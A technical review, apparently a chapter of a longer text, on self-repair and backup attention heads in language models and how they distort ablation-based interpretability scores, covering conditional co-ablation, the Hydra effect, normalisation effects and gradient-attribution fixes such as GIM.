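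To test completeness, Wang and colleagues tried random sets of heads, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a greedy search to make the gap as large as possible. The first two kinds showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete but revealed little wrong with the full one. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09 in the full circuit, 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference, and gaps of similar size in the simpler one. So adding the backups did not make the explanation complete. The sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what was missing.

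Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference. Removing backup head 9.0 lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41 when the name-movers and the negative heads had already been removed.

Newer models can be harder to describe in these terms. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the three tests to models that learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, ablating 20 of the heads that look up the right label reduced a 1.3-nat margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating only the most important of them reduced it by 0.09. The paper does not run the conditional minimality test. Its main explanation for the small single effects is that no head directly writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer, so at least seven are needed to produce the margin. On this explanation, the weight is spread across many heads, as in Edin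 and colleagues' first toy model, and the small effects can occur without backup heads.

### Eleven heads and 1.9 times the damage

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the name-completion circuit again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. The intact model's logit margin was 2.57. The table shows how much of that margin disappeared when they ablated each group of heads.

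| Heads ablated | Separate losses added up | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For random groups of eleven heads, the joint damage was about equal to the sum.

The three name-movers' direct contribution to the margin was 2.52, against 0.57 for the eight backups. Yet the model keeps 89 per cent of its margin without the name-movers, so the usual removal test makes them look unimportant, and even slightly less important than the backups. The correct explanation, that the name-movers write most of the answer, therefore gets a poor removal score.

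Removing the name-movers raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39. This group includes the negative heads, so some of its rise comes from those heads opposing the correct name less strongly.

To test whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues ablated the name-movers again and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The backups still made their normal contribution but could not respond to the ablation. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the response helps preserve the answer.

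Ablating all eleven heads still left about half of the margin. The list of eight is a useful reference, but it probably omits some parts of the model that can supply the answer.

### Measuring each head twice

Mueller had suggested that backups should be fairly easy to find, because researchers can ablate the causes they already know and see what starts to matter. Conditional co-ablation turns this into a ranking:

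1. Choose the main set S, here the three name-movers.
2. With S in place, ablate one other head u and record how the model's logits change.
3. Ablate the whole of S together and record the new logits as a second baseline.
4. With S still ablated, ablate u as well and record the change from that second baseline.
5. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second, and rank all the heads by the result.

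In symbols, where z is the vector of logits with the subscripted heads ablated and z₀ belongs to the intact model:

growth(u) = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z₀ − z_u)

E measures the size of a change over the whole vocabulary as the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore has no effect on E, which is appropriate because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

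A head that matters equally in both conditions gets a growth of zero, however important it is. A backup head gets a high score because its effect is larger once the main heads are removed. For the 141 candidate heads, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts beyond the first intact run, and it needs no gradients.

### Why a silent backup looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that the second measurement can be indispensable. Imagine a switch q that is 1 while the main heads are working and 0 when they are not. A backup b and an irrelevant head n both have an activity of 1, and the model's support for the right answer is

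q + (1 − q) × (activity of b)

While q is 1, the second term is zero and the support is 1 for any value of b. Neither ablating b nor slightly changing its activity affects the support, so its gradient is zero. The same is true of n, which does not appear in the formula.

A score computed for one head in the intact model, using only its activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it, must therefore be the same for b and n. Once q is 0, the support equals b's activity, so ablating b destroys the answer, while ablating n still has no effect.

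The proof shows that such a model can exist, but GPT-2 small is less extreme. Its backup heads contribute a little even in the intact model, and other measurements of the intact model can identify them. Gong and colleagues found that a head's attention to the correct name identifies the backups well, if the researcher knows to look for it. The correlation between a head's activity and that of the name-movers also identifies them well. Neither result contradicts the proof, since the first measurement requires knowledge of the task and the second compares heads with each other.

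### How well the method finds the backups

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of the standard intact-model methods (gradient-based) | 0.665 |
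| Size of effect after removing the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Activity that varies with the name-movers' | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Comparing scores from before and after removing the name-movers seems to matter more than how those scores are measured. The same gradient-based method reached 0.938 when the team used the difference between its two scores. Despite its high figure, conditional co-ablation made some errors near the top of its ranking, where only four of the first eight heads were documented backups.

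Any large disturbance might activate the same heads, so the team also tested the method with heads other than the name-movers as the main set. They searched 5,000 random triples of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. With these as the main set, recovery averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. This is good evidence that the method detects a relationship with the name-movers in particular.

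The backup-head labels might still bias the test towards conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues had also found those heads by ablating the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of backup heads from attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. Three of its five heads were among the original eight. Conditional co-ablation recovered the second list with a score of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating each head alone.

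### Completing the circuit

To test whether the recovered heads improve the explanation, Gong and colleagues measured incompleteness by removing only the name-movers, instead of testing every possible K. They compared the loss from this removal in the full model with the loss from the same removal when only the circuit's heads were running. For the circuit without backups, the two losses differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the highest growth cut the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a difference of 0.50.

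The documented backups lowered it only to 0.30. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, gave the lowest value, 0.18, although only one of the top eight heads was a documented backup. A circuit can evidently reproduce the model's response to this one removal without containing the right heads.

Conditional co-ablation did modestly better than random selection in a second check. The team removed the name-movers along with the eight heads each method chose, then compared the remaining margin with the margin after removing the name-movers and the documented backups. The two margins differed by an average of 0.99 for conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads, so neither was very close given a starting margin of 2.57.

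Gong and colleagues used a different task for eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, because no list of backup heads exists for them. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how well it predicted the second copy. The main set was the four strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding what came next the first time. The method then chose ten more heads to ablate with them.

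In all eight models, ablating these ten heads did more damage than ablating ten random heads, with 1.9 to 22 times the random loss. But ablating the next ten induction heads instead did more damage in three of the eight. Averaged over model families, the best intact-model method did slightly more damage, at 6.86 times the random loss against 6.70.

The method still finds heads that matter here, but without the large advantage it had on GPT-2 small. This experiment also cannot show that the chosen heads are backups. Gong and colleagues say of GPT-2 small that a large fall after removing a head does not identify it as a backup, because disrupting unrelated parts of the network can also hurt the task.

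Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent whether something is alive. It removed the main circuit's connections and searched the rest of the network again. The second search found almost nothing in any of the four models, though the paper acknowledges that it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

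Conditional co-ablation also needs the main set of heads in advance, because it does not find the name-movers itself. Gong and colleagues treat that as a separate problem. An incomplete set does little harm, since the method still scored 0.94 when given only one of the three name-movers. Including wrong heads does more harm, and adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the score to 0.74. A tester who starts with a partly mistaken explanation may therefore misidentify some of the backups.

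### Does an explanation owe us the backup?

If a backup head really were inactive in the intact model, an explanation that left it out would not obviously be worse.

Faithfulness concerns what the model did, and an inactive backup head contributed nothing to that. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes preemption as a case where the second route is prevented from operating. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can hit it, an explanation that mentions only Suzy's rock still identifies the cause correctly.

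The obligation also has no clear limit. Which heads count as backups depends on which heads someone removes, as the experiment with the wrong triples shows. Each of the circuit's 67 million subsets could have its own backups, and nobody could list them all.

Including backups matters to anyone hoping to use a circuit to switch a behaviour off because, as Gong and colleagues point out, a circuit can explain the intact model but stop explaining it as soon as someone intervenes. Mueller adds that if models store some kinds of behaviour redundantly more often than others, researchers who leave out redundant causes will systematically miss those kinds.

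Wang and colleagues also want the explanation to include both of their identical circuits, because the model uses both. That argument applies to circuits that run in parallel, but not to a backup that stays inactive until the other circuit fails.

Engineers face a similar problem with backup components. *Darmok* (2026), which describes a system for solving cryptic crosswords, reports that removing almost any one of the system's later stages changed the result by at most one clue over 16 puzzles. Its developers had added those stages to solve clues that earlier stages could not, and they compare the stages to backup servers, which contribute nothing on a day when nothing fails. An account of how the system solved one puzzle can reasonably leave out a stage that was not needed, but a description of how the system is built should include it.

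The same distinction seems right for language models. An explanation of how the model produced "Mary" can leave out backup heads that were inactive, but a claim that the model needs the name-mover heads must account for the backups, because their existence makes that claim false.

GPT-2 small is slightly less clear-cut than this, because its backup heads are already active in the intact model. They contribute 0.57 to the margin there, and ablating them lowers the margin by 0.30 even with the name-movers in place. Even an account of the intact model alone should therefore mention them as minor contributors. It does not have to include the further 1.11 that they add once the name-movers are removed, although that extra contribution partly explains why the name-movers' removal score is so low.

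## Self-repair measured across whole language models

GPT-2 small's name-mover heads contribute far more to the answer than the model loses when they are removed, but this was measured on one artificial task in a small model. Later studies found the same mismatch on factual prompts, ordinary web text and true-or-false judgements, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. The cause of the mismatch is less settled, and how we should interpret a low removal score depends on that cause.

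### What a component writes and what the model loses

The last step from the residual stream to the logits is nearly linear, so a researcher can pass one component's output through that step alone. This gives the component's direct effect, the amount it adds to the correct token's logit by itself, without any ablation. Measuring the total effect requires a second run with the component ablated, so that the outputs of later components can change in response.

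Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between two changes that an ablation causes:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Ablating it changes its direct effect by −0.5, and the logit would also fall by 0.5 if nothing else in the network changed. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Other changes in the network have then made up 60 per cent of the loss, and a removal score measures only the remaining drop of 0.2.

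The figure can also be negative. If the logit fell by 0.8, later components must have relied on the head and worked less well without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Breakage and repair can occur together, so the formula gives the net effect of the two. It does not identify what caused the repair.

### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that stop just before a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the model's top choice. For each prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn, replacing its values with those from 15 other prompts, and recorded how the direct effect of each later layer changed.

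They expected a layer's total effect, measured by ablation, to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing a layer takes away its output and may also break later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. The two measures were also poorly correlated in all but the late layers, so before those layers the direct effect was a poor guide to the damage that removal would do.

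Part of the explanation is that other attention layers can compensate. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before, while the contributions of the remaining attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect.

The late MLP layers compensate in another way. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the most likely token, which the team calls erasure. When an attention layer that promotes this token is ablated, they lower it by less. Changes in attention account for more of the response after early ablations, but by layer 23 almost all of it comes from the erasing MLPs.

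At layer 23, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the later layers' response explained 92 per cent of the variation. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A removal score there would capture less than a third of the layer's direct effect.

Self-repair does not require dropout, since DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without it and the model still compensates. Dropout could nevertheless have encouraged self-repair in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had suspected that it caused the backup heads. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can work without that component.

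### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample of language, and removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of its training data. For many heads, ablation harmed the model's predictions by less than the head's direct effect. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2, other Pythia models and Llama-7B, mainly in the later layers. The comparison between models used only the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, because most heads matter on only a small share of tokens.

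Some of the repaired heads were in Pythia-1B's last layer. Attention and MLPs run side by side in this model, so no later head or neuron could compensate for their ablation. The only step left before the conversion to logits is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that is left.

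For a head in the last layer, with S as the divisor before ablation and S′ as the divisor after it, the arithmetic is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Amplifying the existing logit adds 0.2, and losing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. The decrease of about 2 per cent from S to S′ offsets nearly two-fifths of the head's contribution, although no other component's output has changed.

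The ablation method affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91 per cent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For a last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit where the head had been promoting that token, so a helpful head would get the removal score of a harmful one.

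Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets an average of around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect across many layers. They treat this as a rough indication. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw values were so extreme. They note that the average could partly mean that normalisation offsets more than the whole direct effect on 30 per cent of tokens.

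Other components do change their output when a head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda found that individual neurons in the last MLP layer perform the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole layers. These neurons lower the logit that a head raises, and lower it less when the head is removed. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases.

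However, the neurons responsible for self-repair vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens. These strongest neurons account for only part of the response, since roughly 40 per cent of the layer's neurons change a little, in directions that largely cancel out.

Copy suppression is the same kind of response in an attention head, such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights alone to check how the name-mover heads' output would affect what later heads attend to. They found signs of both this response and the opposite response in backup heads.

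The amount of repair also varies greatly between prompts. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. For the same head, repair ranged from very little to more than the head's whole direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head. One head with a substantial direct effect showed no clear relation between that effect and the loss from ablating the head. This rules out any simple correction, such as multiplying every removal score by a fixed factor.

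### When the ranking survives

Rushing and Nanda still defend ablation for finding circuits. A circuit search only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, so it doesn't need the exact size of the effect. Also, a few components matter a great deal and most hardly matter at all. Suppose three heads contribute 5, 0.5 and 0.05 logits, and the network compensates for 70 per cent of the effect of removing the largest. Removing that head still lowers the output by 1.5 logits, which is more than removing either of the others would, even if nothing compensated for them. McGrath and colleagues likewise note that automated ablation keeps some signal because compensation is usually incomplete.

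This argument is good when components differ tenfold but weaker when they are closer together. A head that contributes 1 logit and has 70 per cent of it repaired scores 0.3, below an unrepaired head that contributes 0.5. Rushing and Nanda accept that a search may misclassify borderline components, and that repair can be complete or even excessive on narrow tasks. GPT-2 small's name-completion task is close to such a case, since removing the name-movers there hurts performance slightly less than removing their backups.

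The defence also assumes that repair does not increase much with importance. McGrath and colleagues suspect that it does, writing that "more important network components are more likely to be robust to ablation". If they are right, repair narrows the differences that are supposed to protect the ranking. And because the defence concerns the order of components within one model, it does not support comparing scores between models.

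### Why a network would compensate at all

Layers are not ablated in ordinary use, so it is odd that training protects models against it. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour an explanation called iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft prediction and each layer reduces its remaining error. Under this explanation, several heads can do the same job. The earliest one does it and in effect marks it as done, but if that head is ablated, a later head can do the job instead.

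Some evidence fits this hypothesis. One head in GPT-2 Medium contributes less when experimenters add its own output to its input, as if that output signalled that the work was finished. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads begin copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. However, heads for some basic jobs, such as finding the previous token, do not appear to be repaired, so the hypothesis may apply to only some parts of a network.

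### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single clear mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, but that ablation is too crude to reveal it. Ablation compares only two states, with the component present and with it absent. If another component contributes more after the ablation, researchers cannot tell from this comparison whether it is a backup that switched on or had been responding to the signal all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal.

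Versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, the team identified a small core of neurons that accounts for much of the verdict, one neuron in Llama and two in each of the others. Replacing the core's value with its value from the partner statement removed between 52.7 and 56.6 per cent of the model's total margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

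Suppose the core's activity is a on the statement and a′ on its partner. Their midpoint, m, gives no indication of which statement is true. If an experimenter sets the core to any value v, the dose is

dose = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the core as it was, 0 removes its true-or-false signal, and −1 replaces that signal with the opposite one.

On this scale, standard ablations can reverse or strengthen a neuron's signal instead of simply removing it. If a neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which takes the neuron well past its usual value for "false". On the false statement it gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct signal.

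Mean ablation has an average dose of 0 if the reference set is balanced, but in these models the dose for a single pair could be as large as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, with about equal probability. Some of the prompt-to-prompt variation in self-repair may therefore come from uneven doses. The size of this effect on ordinary text is unknown, because Ahmad and colleagues measured doses only on tasks with paired prompts.

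### Counterweights and relays

At each dose, the team measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the right verdict. These parts were single neurons or directions in an attention head's output. For each one, they replaced its activity with its value on the partner statement, computed at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. Within the natural range of the core's activity, from −1 to +1, the results followed an approximately straight line:

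E(dose) = own + gain × dose

E is the part's contribution to the verdict. "Own" is its contribution when the core is neutral, and "gain" is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. As the core's signal weakens, a part with positive gain (a relay) contributes less, and a part with negative gain (a counterweight) contributes more.

One neuron in Mistral has an own value of −0.39 and a gain of −0.40. According to the line, its contribution should be −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core is neutral and about zero when the core's signal is reversed. The measured values were about −0.76 in the intact model and 0.04 with the signal reversed, both close to the line. Neutralising the core raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40, which would count as repair in a deletion study, even though the neuron still pushes against the right verdict, about half as strongly as before.

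Of the 81 parts that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had gains near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight line by fitting it to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicting the results at +½ and −½. The line accounted for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Curved fits predicted the new points better, but the curvature was small and barely changed the estimated gains.

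The strength of the coupling can be partly predicted from the weights, without any intervention. In each model, parts whose input weights lined up with the core's output tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. The responses also appeared in versions of the models without instruction training.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the three neurons they audited, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This need not contradict the earlier estimate of 30 per cent, because the interventions differ. The audit swapped one value for another, which need not shrink the residual stream, whereas the earlier estimate came from deletion, which usually does. The team says that its audit does not apply to deletions, so normalisation remains a possible explanation for the scores that most researchers report.

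They also tested the law on GPT-2 small by swapping two of its name-mover heads. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the line, all with negative gains. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had the strongest gain, about seven times the next largest. An eighth head had a curved response, which became straight when the team held head 10.7 at its swapped value.

Independent evidence suggests that opposition between components is common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of successive layers on about 100,000 tokens in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated outputs and −1 means exact opposites. The pattern emerged during training. When the team changed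 the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it.

GPT-2 was one of the two families without this reversal between neighbouring layers, even though it has a strong copy-suppression head. The reversal is therefore different from a counterweight, which can be many layers away from the component it opposes. It does show that a component's output may be partly undone even without ablation.

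Apart from the GPT-2 small test, the dose experiments cover only one type of question at a single answer position. The team chose the parts because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake", so 52 to 16 is not an estimate of how common counterweights are in general. Most responses level off outside the natural range, where the law no longer holds. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out a true dormant backup, which would have almost no link to the core in the intact model and become active only after ablation.

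### Released opposition or a spare copy

Opposition and redundancy can produce the same removal score. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy networks in which removing a component leaves the output unchanged. In one, a later part cancels the component, so the output is always zero. In the other, a later part replaces the component whenever it is missing, so the output keeps its full value.

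The table shows a milder version, in which head P adds 1 logit to the answer but ablating P lowers the answer's logit by only 0.3. The suppressor column follows an example from Rushing and Nanda.

| | P with a suppressor | P with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Other part's output, P intact | −0.7 | 0 |
| Other part's output, P ablated | 0 | +0.7 |
| Answer's logit in the intact model | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Loss from ablating P | 0.3 | 0.3 |
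| Loss from ablating the other part | −0.7 (a gain) | 0 |
| Loss from ablating both | 0.3 | 1.0 |

P has the same direct effect, the same loss and the same measured self-repair of 0.7 in both networks. The network with a suppressor has no second copy of the evidence, so nothing supports the answer once P is gone. The loss of 0.3 accurately measures P's net effect and equals the model's whole output, so a score expressed as a share of that output would give P the maximum. In the network with a backup, the same loss is only 30 per cent of the output, so the correct explanation that P wrote the answer gets a poor score because of redundancy.

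Ablating both parts shows whether the other part is a suppressor or a backup. The joint loss is no larger than the loss from ablating P alone if it is a suppressor, and much larger if it is a backup. If normalisation causes the self-repair instead, there is no other part to find, and the remedy is to hold the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda recommend.

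Ahmad and colleagues describe self-repair as the release of opposition, but they define a counterweight only by its negative gain, so their definition covers both columns of the table. One attention direction in Mistral has an own value of +0.30 and a gain of −0.08, so it contributes 0.22 to the right verdict in the intact model and 0.30 when the core is neutral. This is a small backup that responds gradually, since it supports the verdict throughout, and more strongly when the core fails.

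The backup heads in GPT-2 small look similar. Five of the seven heads that followed the law there are documented backups. These backups already support the correct name in the intact model. Gong and colleagues measured a large joint loss when they ablated the backups and name-movers together, which fits the backup column. The straight lines are therefore good evidence against a backup that switches on suddenly, but much weaker evidence against redundancy.

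### The same damage in small and large models

Both explanations seem to apply in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the name-completion task and ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the correct name. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads suppressing the name less and 0.51 from all other heads and MLP layers, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The 0.51 is a net figure, so it may include the effects of suppressors that the team did not identify.

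In the intact model, the copy-suppression heads had been subtracting 0.41 logits, so most of their opposition disappeared. They can restore at most 0.41 logits, which is what they would add by no longer suppressing at all. When the team ablated 20 or more retrieval heads, the other remaining components supplied at least twice as much repair as the copy-suppression heads.

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. The contributions of the top ten heads vary between models, so the team estimated what happens in each model when ablation removes exactly 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

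| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Self-repair | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Loss in the model's margin | about −0.05 (a gain) | about 0.38 |
| Opposition from copy suppression in the intact model | about 1.1 | 0.2 |

A removal test would rate these heads as slightly harmful in the small model and clearly useful in the large one, although they directly contribute the same amount to the answer in both. Removing them reduced the copy-suppression heads' opposition to the answer much more in the small model. The small model's other attention heads also compensated more. In a separate comparison, they offset about 80 per cent of the effect that remained after the drop in opposition, against about 9 per cent in the 12-billion-parameter model.

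The team saw the same trend in the OPT family of models, but only for this one task. Larger models could still be more redundant in other skills. Even so, the result means that a higher removal score in a larger model is not evidence of a better explanation unless someone has also measured how the rest of the network responds.

The rest of the network can respond even when a component is degraded rather than deleted. Gupta and colleagues also stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads kept working and lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the model's margin fell by only 0.54.

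## Attention that shifts its weight to duplicate information

In the cases so far, later components or normalisation made up for an ablation. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of self-repair that happens inside a single attention head and requires only two positions in the text that carry the same information.

### Scores, weights and values

An attention head builds its output at one position from information at others. It first gives each of those positions an attention score, by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from the other one. A function called softmax then turns the scores a into weights s:

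sⱼ = e^aⱼ / Σₖ e^aₖ

The weights are positive and sum to 1. Each position also supplies a value, V, the information to be copied. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

In Edin and colleagues' example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing a score here means lowering it until its position gets practically no weight.

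| Score removed | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Because the weights must sum to 1, the weight taken from the first position moves to other positions, nearly all of it to the second, which holds the same value. Ordinary attention here implements the same A-or-B model as before.

The duplicates don't have to be exact. If the second value were 0.6, removing the second score would raise the output from 0.8 to 1. The second position would then count as harmful in a single-removal test, even though its value supports the answer.

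### Why the gradient is also near zero

Removing components one at a time takes a separate run for each, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which a single backward pass computes for every component. They multiply each gradient by the difference between the component's actual value and its replacement. Circuit researchers call this attribution patching.

Gradients might seem to avoid the problem, since they involve only tiny changes and never empty a position of its weight. But softmax moves the weight in the same way when the change is tiny. Let z be the logit of the answer, and let gₖ be the rate at which z rises as position k gains weight. Raising the score aⱼ slightly increases its own weight at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and reduces every other weight at the rate sⱼsₖ. Adding up the effects on z gives

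∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × [gⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − Σ gₖsₖ], summing over every k except j.

Now suppose all the positions with substantial weight help the answer equally, so each g is about c. The other weights sum to 1 − sⱼ, and the bracket becomes c(1 − sⱼ) − c(1 − sⱼ), which is zero. Putting more weight on one duplicate gives the answer no net gain, because that weight comes off the other.

The result is near zero rather than exactly zero because softmax never gives a position zero weight. With scores of 8, 8 and 0, for example, the third position has a weight of about 0.00017, and the gradient of the head's output with respect to the first score is about 0.00008.

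Gradient methods miss less here than single removal does. The gradient with respect to the first *value* is its attention weight, 0.5, so a gradient method still credits the information stored at that position. It misses the components that made the head attend there, which act through the queries and keys. Deleting the word removes both its score and its value, and the output does not fall at all.

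### Three changes to the backward pass

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) changes how gradients are computed in three ways. It doesn't change the forward pass, so the model's answers stay the same.

The first is a higher softmax temperature. Temperature divides the scores before softmax, and a higher one evens out the weights. At the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues chose, scores of 8, 8 and 0 act like 4, 4 and 0. The third position's weight rises to about 0.009, and the gradient for the first score rises to about 0.002, some 27 times its previous value. The signal returns because the third position, which holds a different value from the duplicates, now has enough weight to affect the gradient. If the third value were also 1, the gradient would correctly be zero at every temperature, because no change in attention could alter the output.

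The restored gradient is still very small compared with the joint effect of 1, so raising the temperature strengthens the signal but does not recover its true size. Edin and colleagues tried temperatures up to 100 and found that very high ones made the explanations worse.

The second change freezes layer normalisation by treating its divisor as a constant, which prevents the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair.

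The third change divides gradients wherever the network multiplies two quantities. If a model computes 3 × 4 = 12, multiplying each input by its gradient credits each with 12, for a total of 24. Halving the gradients gives each input 6. GIM does this where attention weights multiply values, where queries multiply keys, and at a similar step in the MLP layers. The rule comes from AttnLRP, an earlier method.

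### Removing two scores together

To look for this kind of self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues selected sets of attention weights that included at least one of the most important 1 per cent. In each set, at least two positions had to have weights above 0.01, and all such positions had to help the answer by similar amounts per unit of weight. They then compared the effect of removing the two highest scores at once with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

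The joint effect was consistently larger, as the A-or-B pattern predicts. The same was true for sets of three scores, where the gradient at the higher temperature also came closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient or the sum of single removals did.

They calculated these effects within the attention step, without running the rest of the model, so that no other component could compensate. This isolates the mechanism but does not show how much the final output would have changed. They describe attention self-repair as common, but they selected cases where the derivation predicts it. When they loosened the selection rule, the added cases showed less self-repair. The results are therefore stronger evidence that self-repair occurs in trained models than of how often it matters.

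### Comparison with other methods

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using six datasets that covered yes-or-no questions, fact-checking, sentiment and hate speech. They replaced tokens with a space and measured the average fall in the model's output as a share of its original value.

The table shows results on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, averaged over the three Llama and two Qwen models. All the methods listed are based on gradients.

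| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| TransformerLRP | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| AttnLRP | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| GIM | 0.65 | 0.38 |

GIM had the best scores for most combinations of model and dataset, and it beat the first four methods in the table by a wide margin. Its lead over AttnLRP was small, and the two scored about the same on FEVER. AttnLRP already divides gradients but doesn't correct for duplicate information in attention, so it is unclear where GIM's improvement comes from.

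Edin and colleagues also measured the effect of each change separately. The next table shows their average results for the five smaller models on four datasets: FEVER, SciFact (also fact-checking), film reviews and tweets.

| Backward pass | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Higher temperature only | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Frozen normalisation only | 0.44 | 0.56 |
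| Divided gradients only | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Frozen normalisation and divided gradients | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| All three (GIM) | 0.67 | 0.31 |

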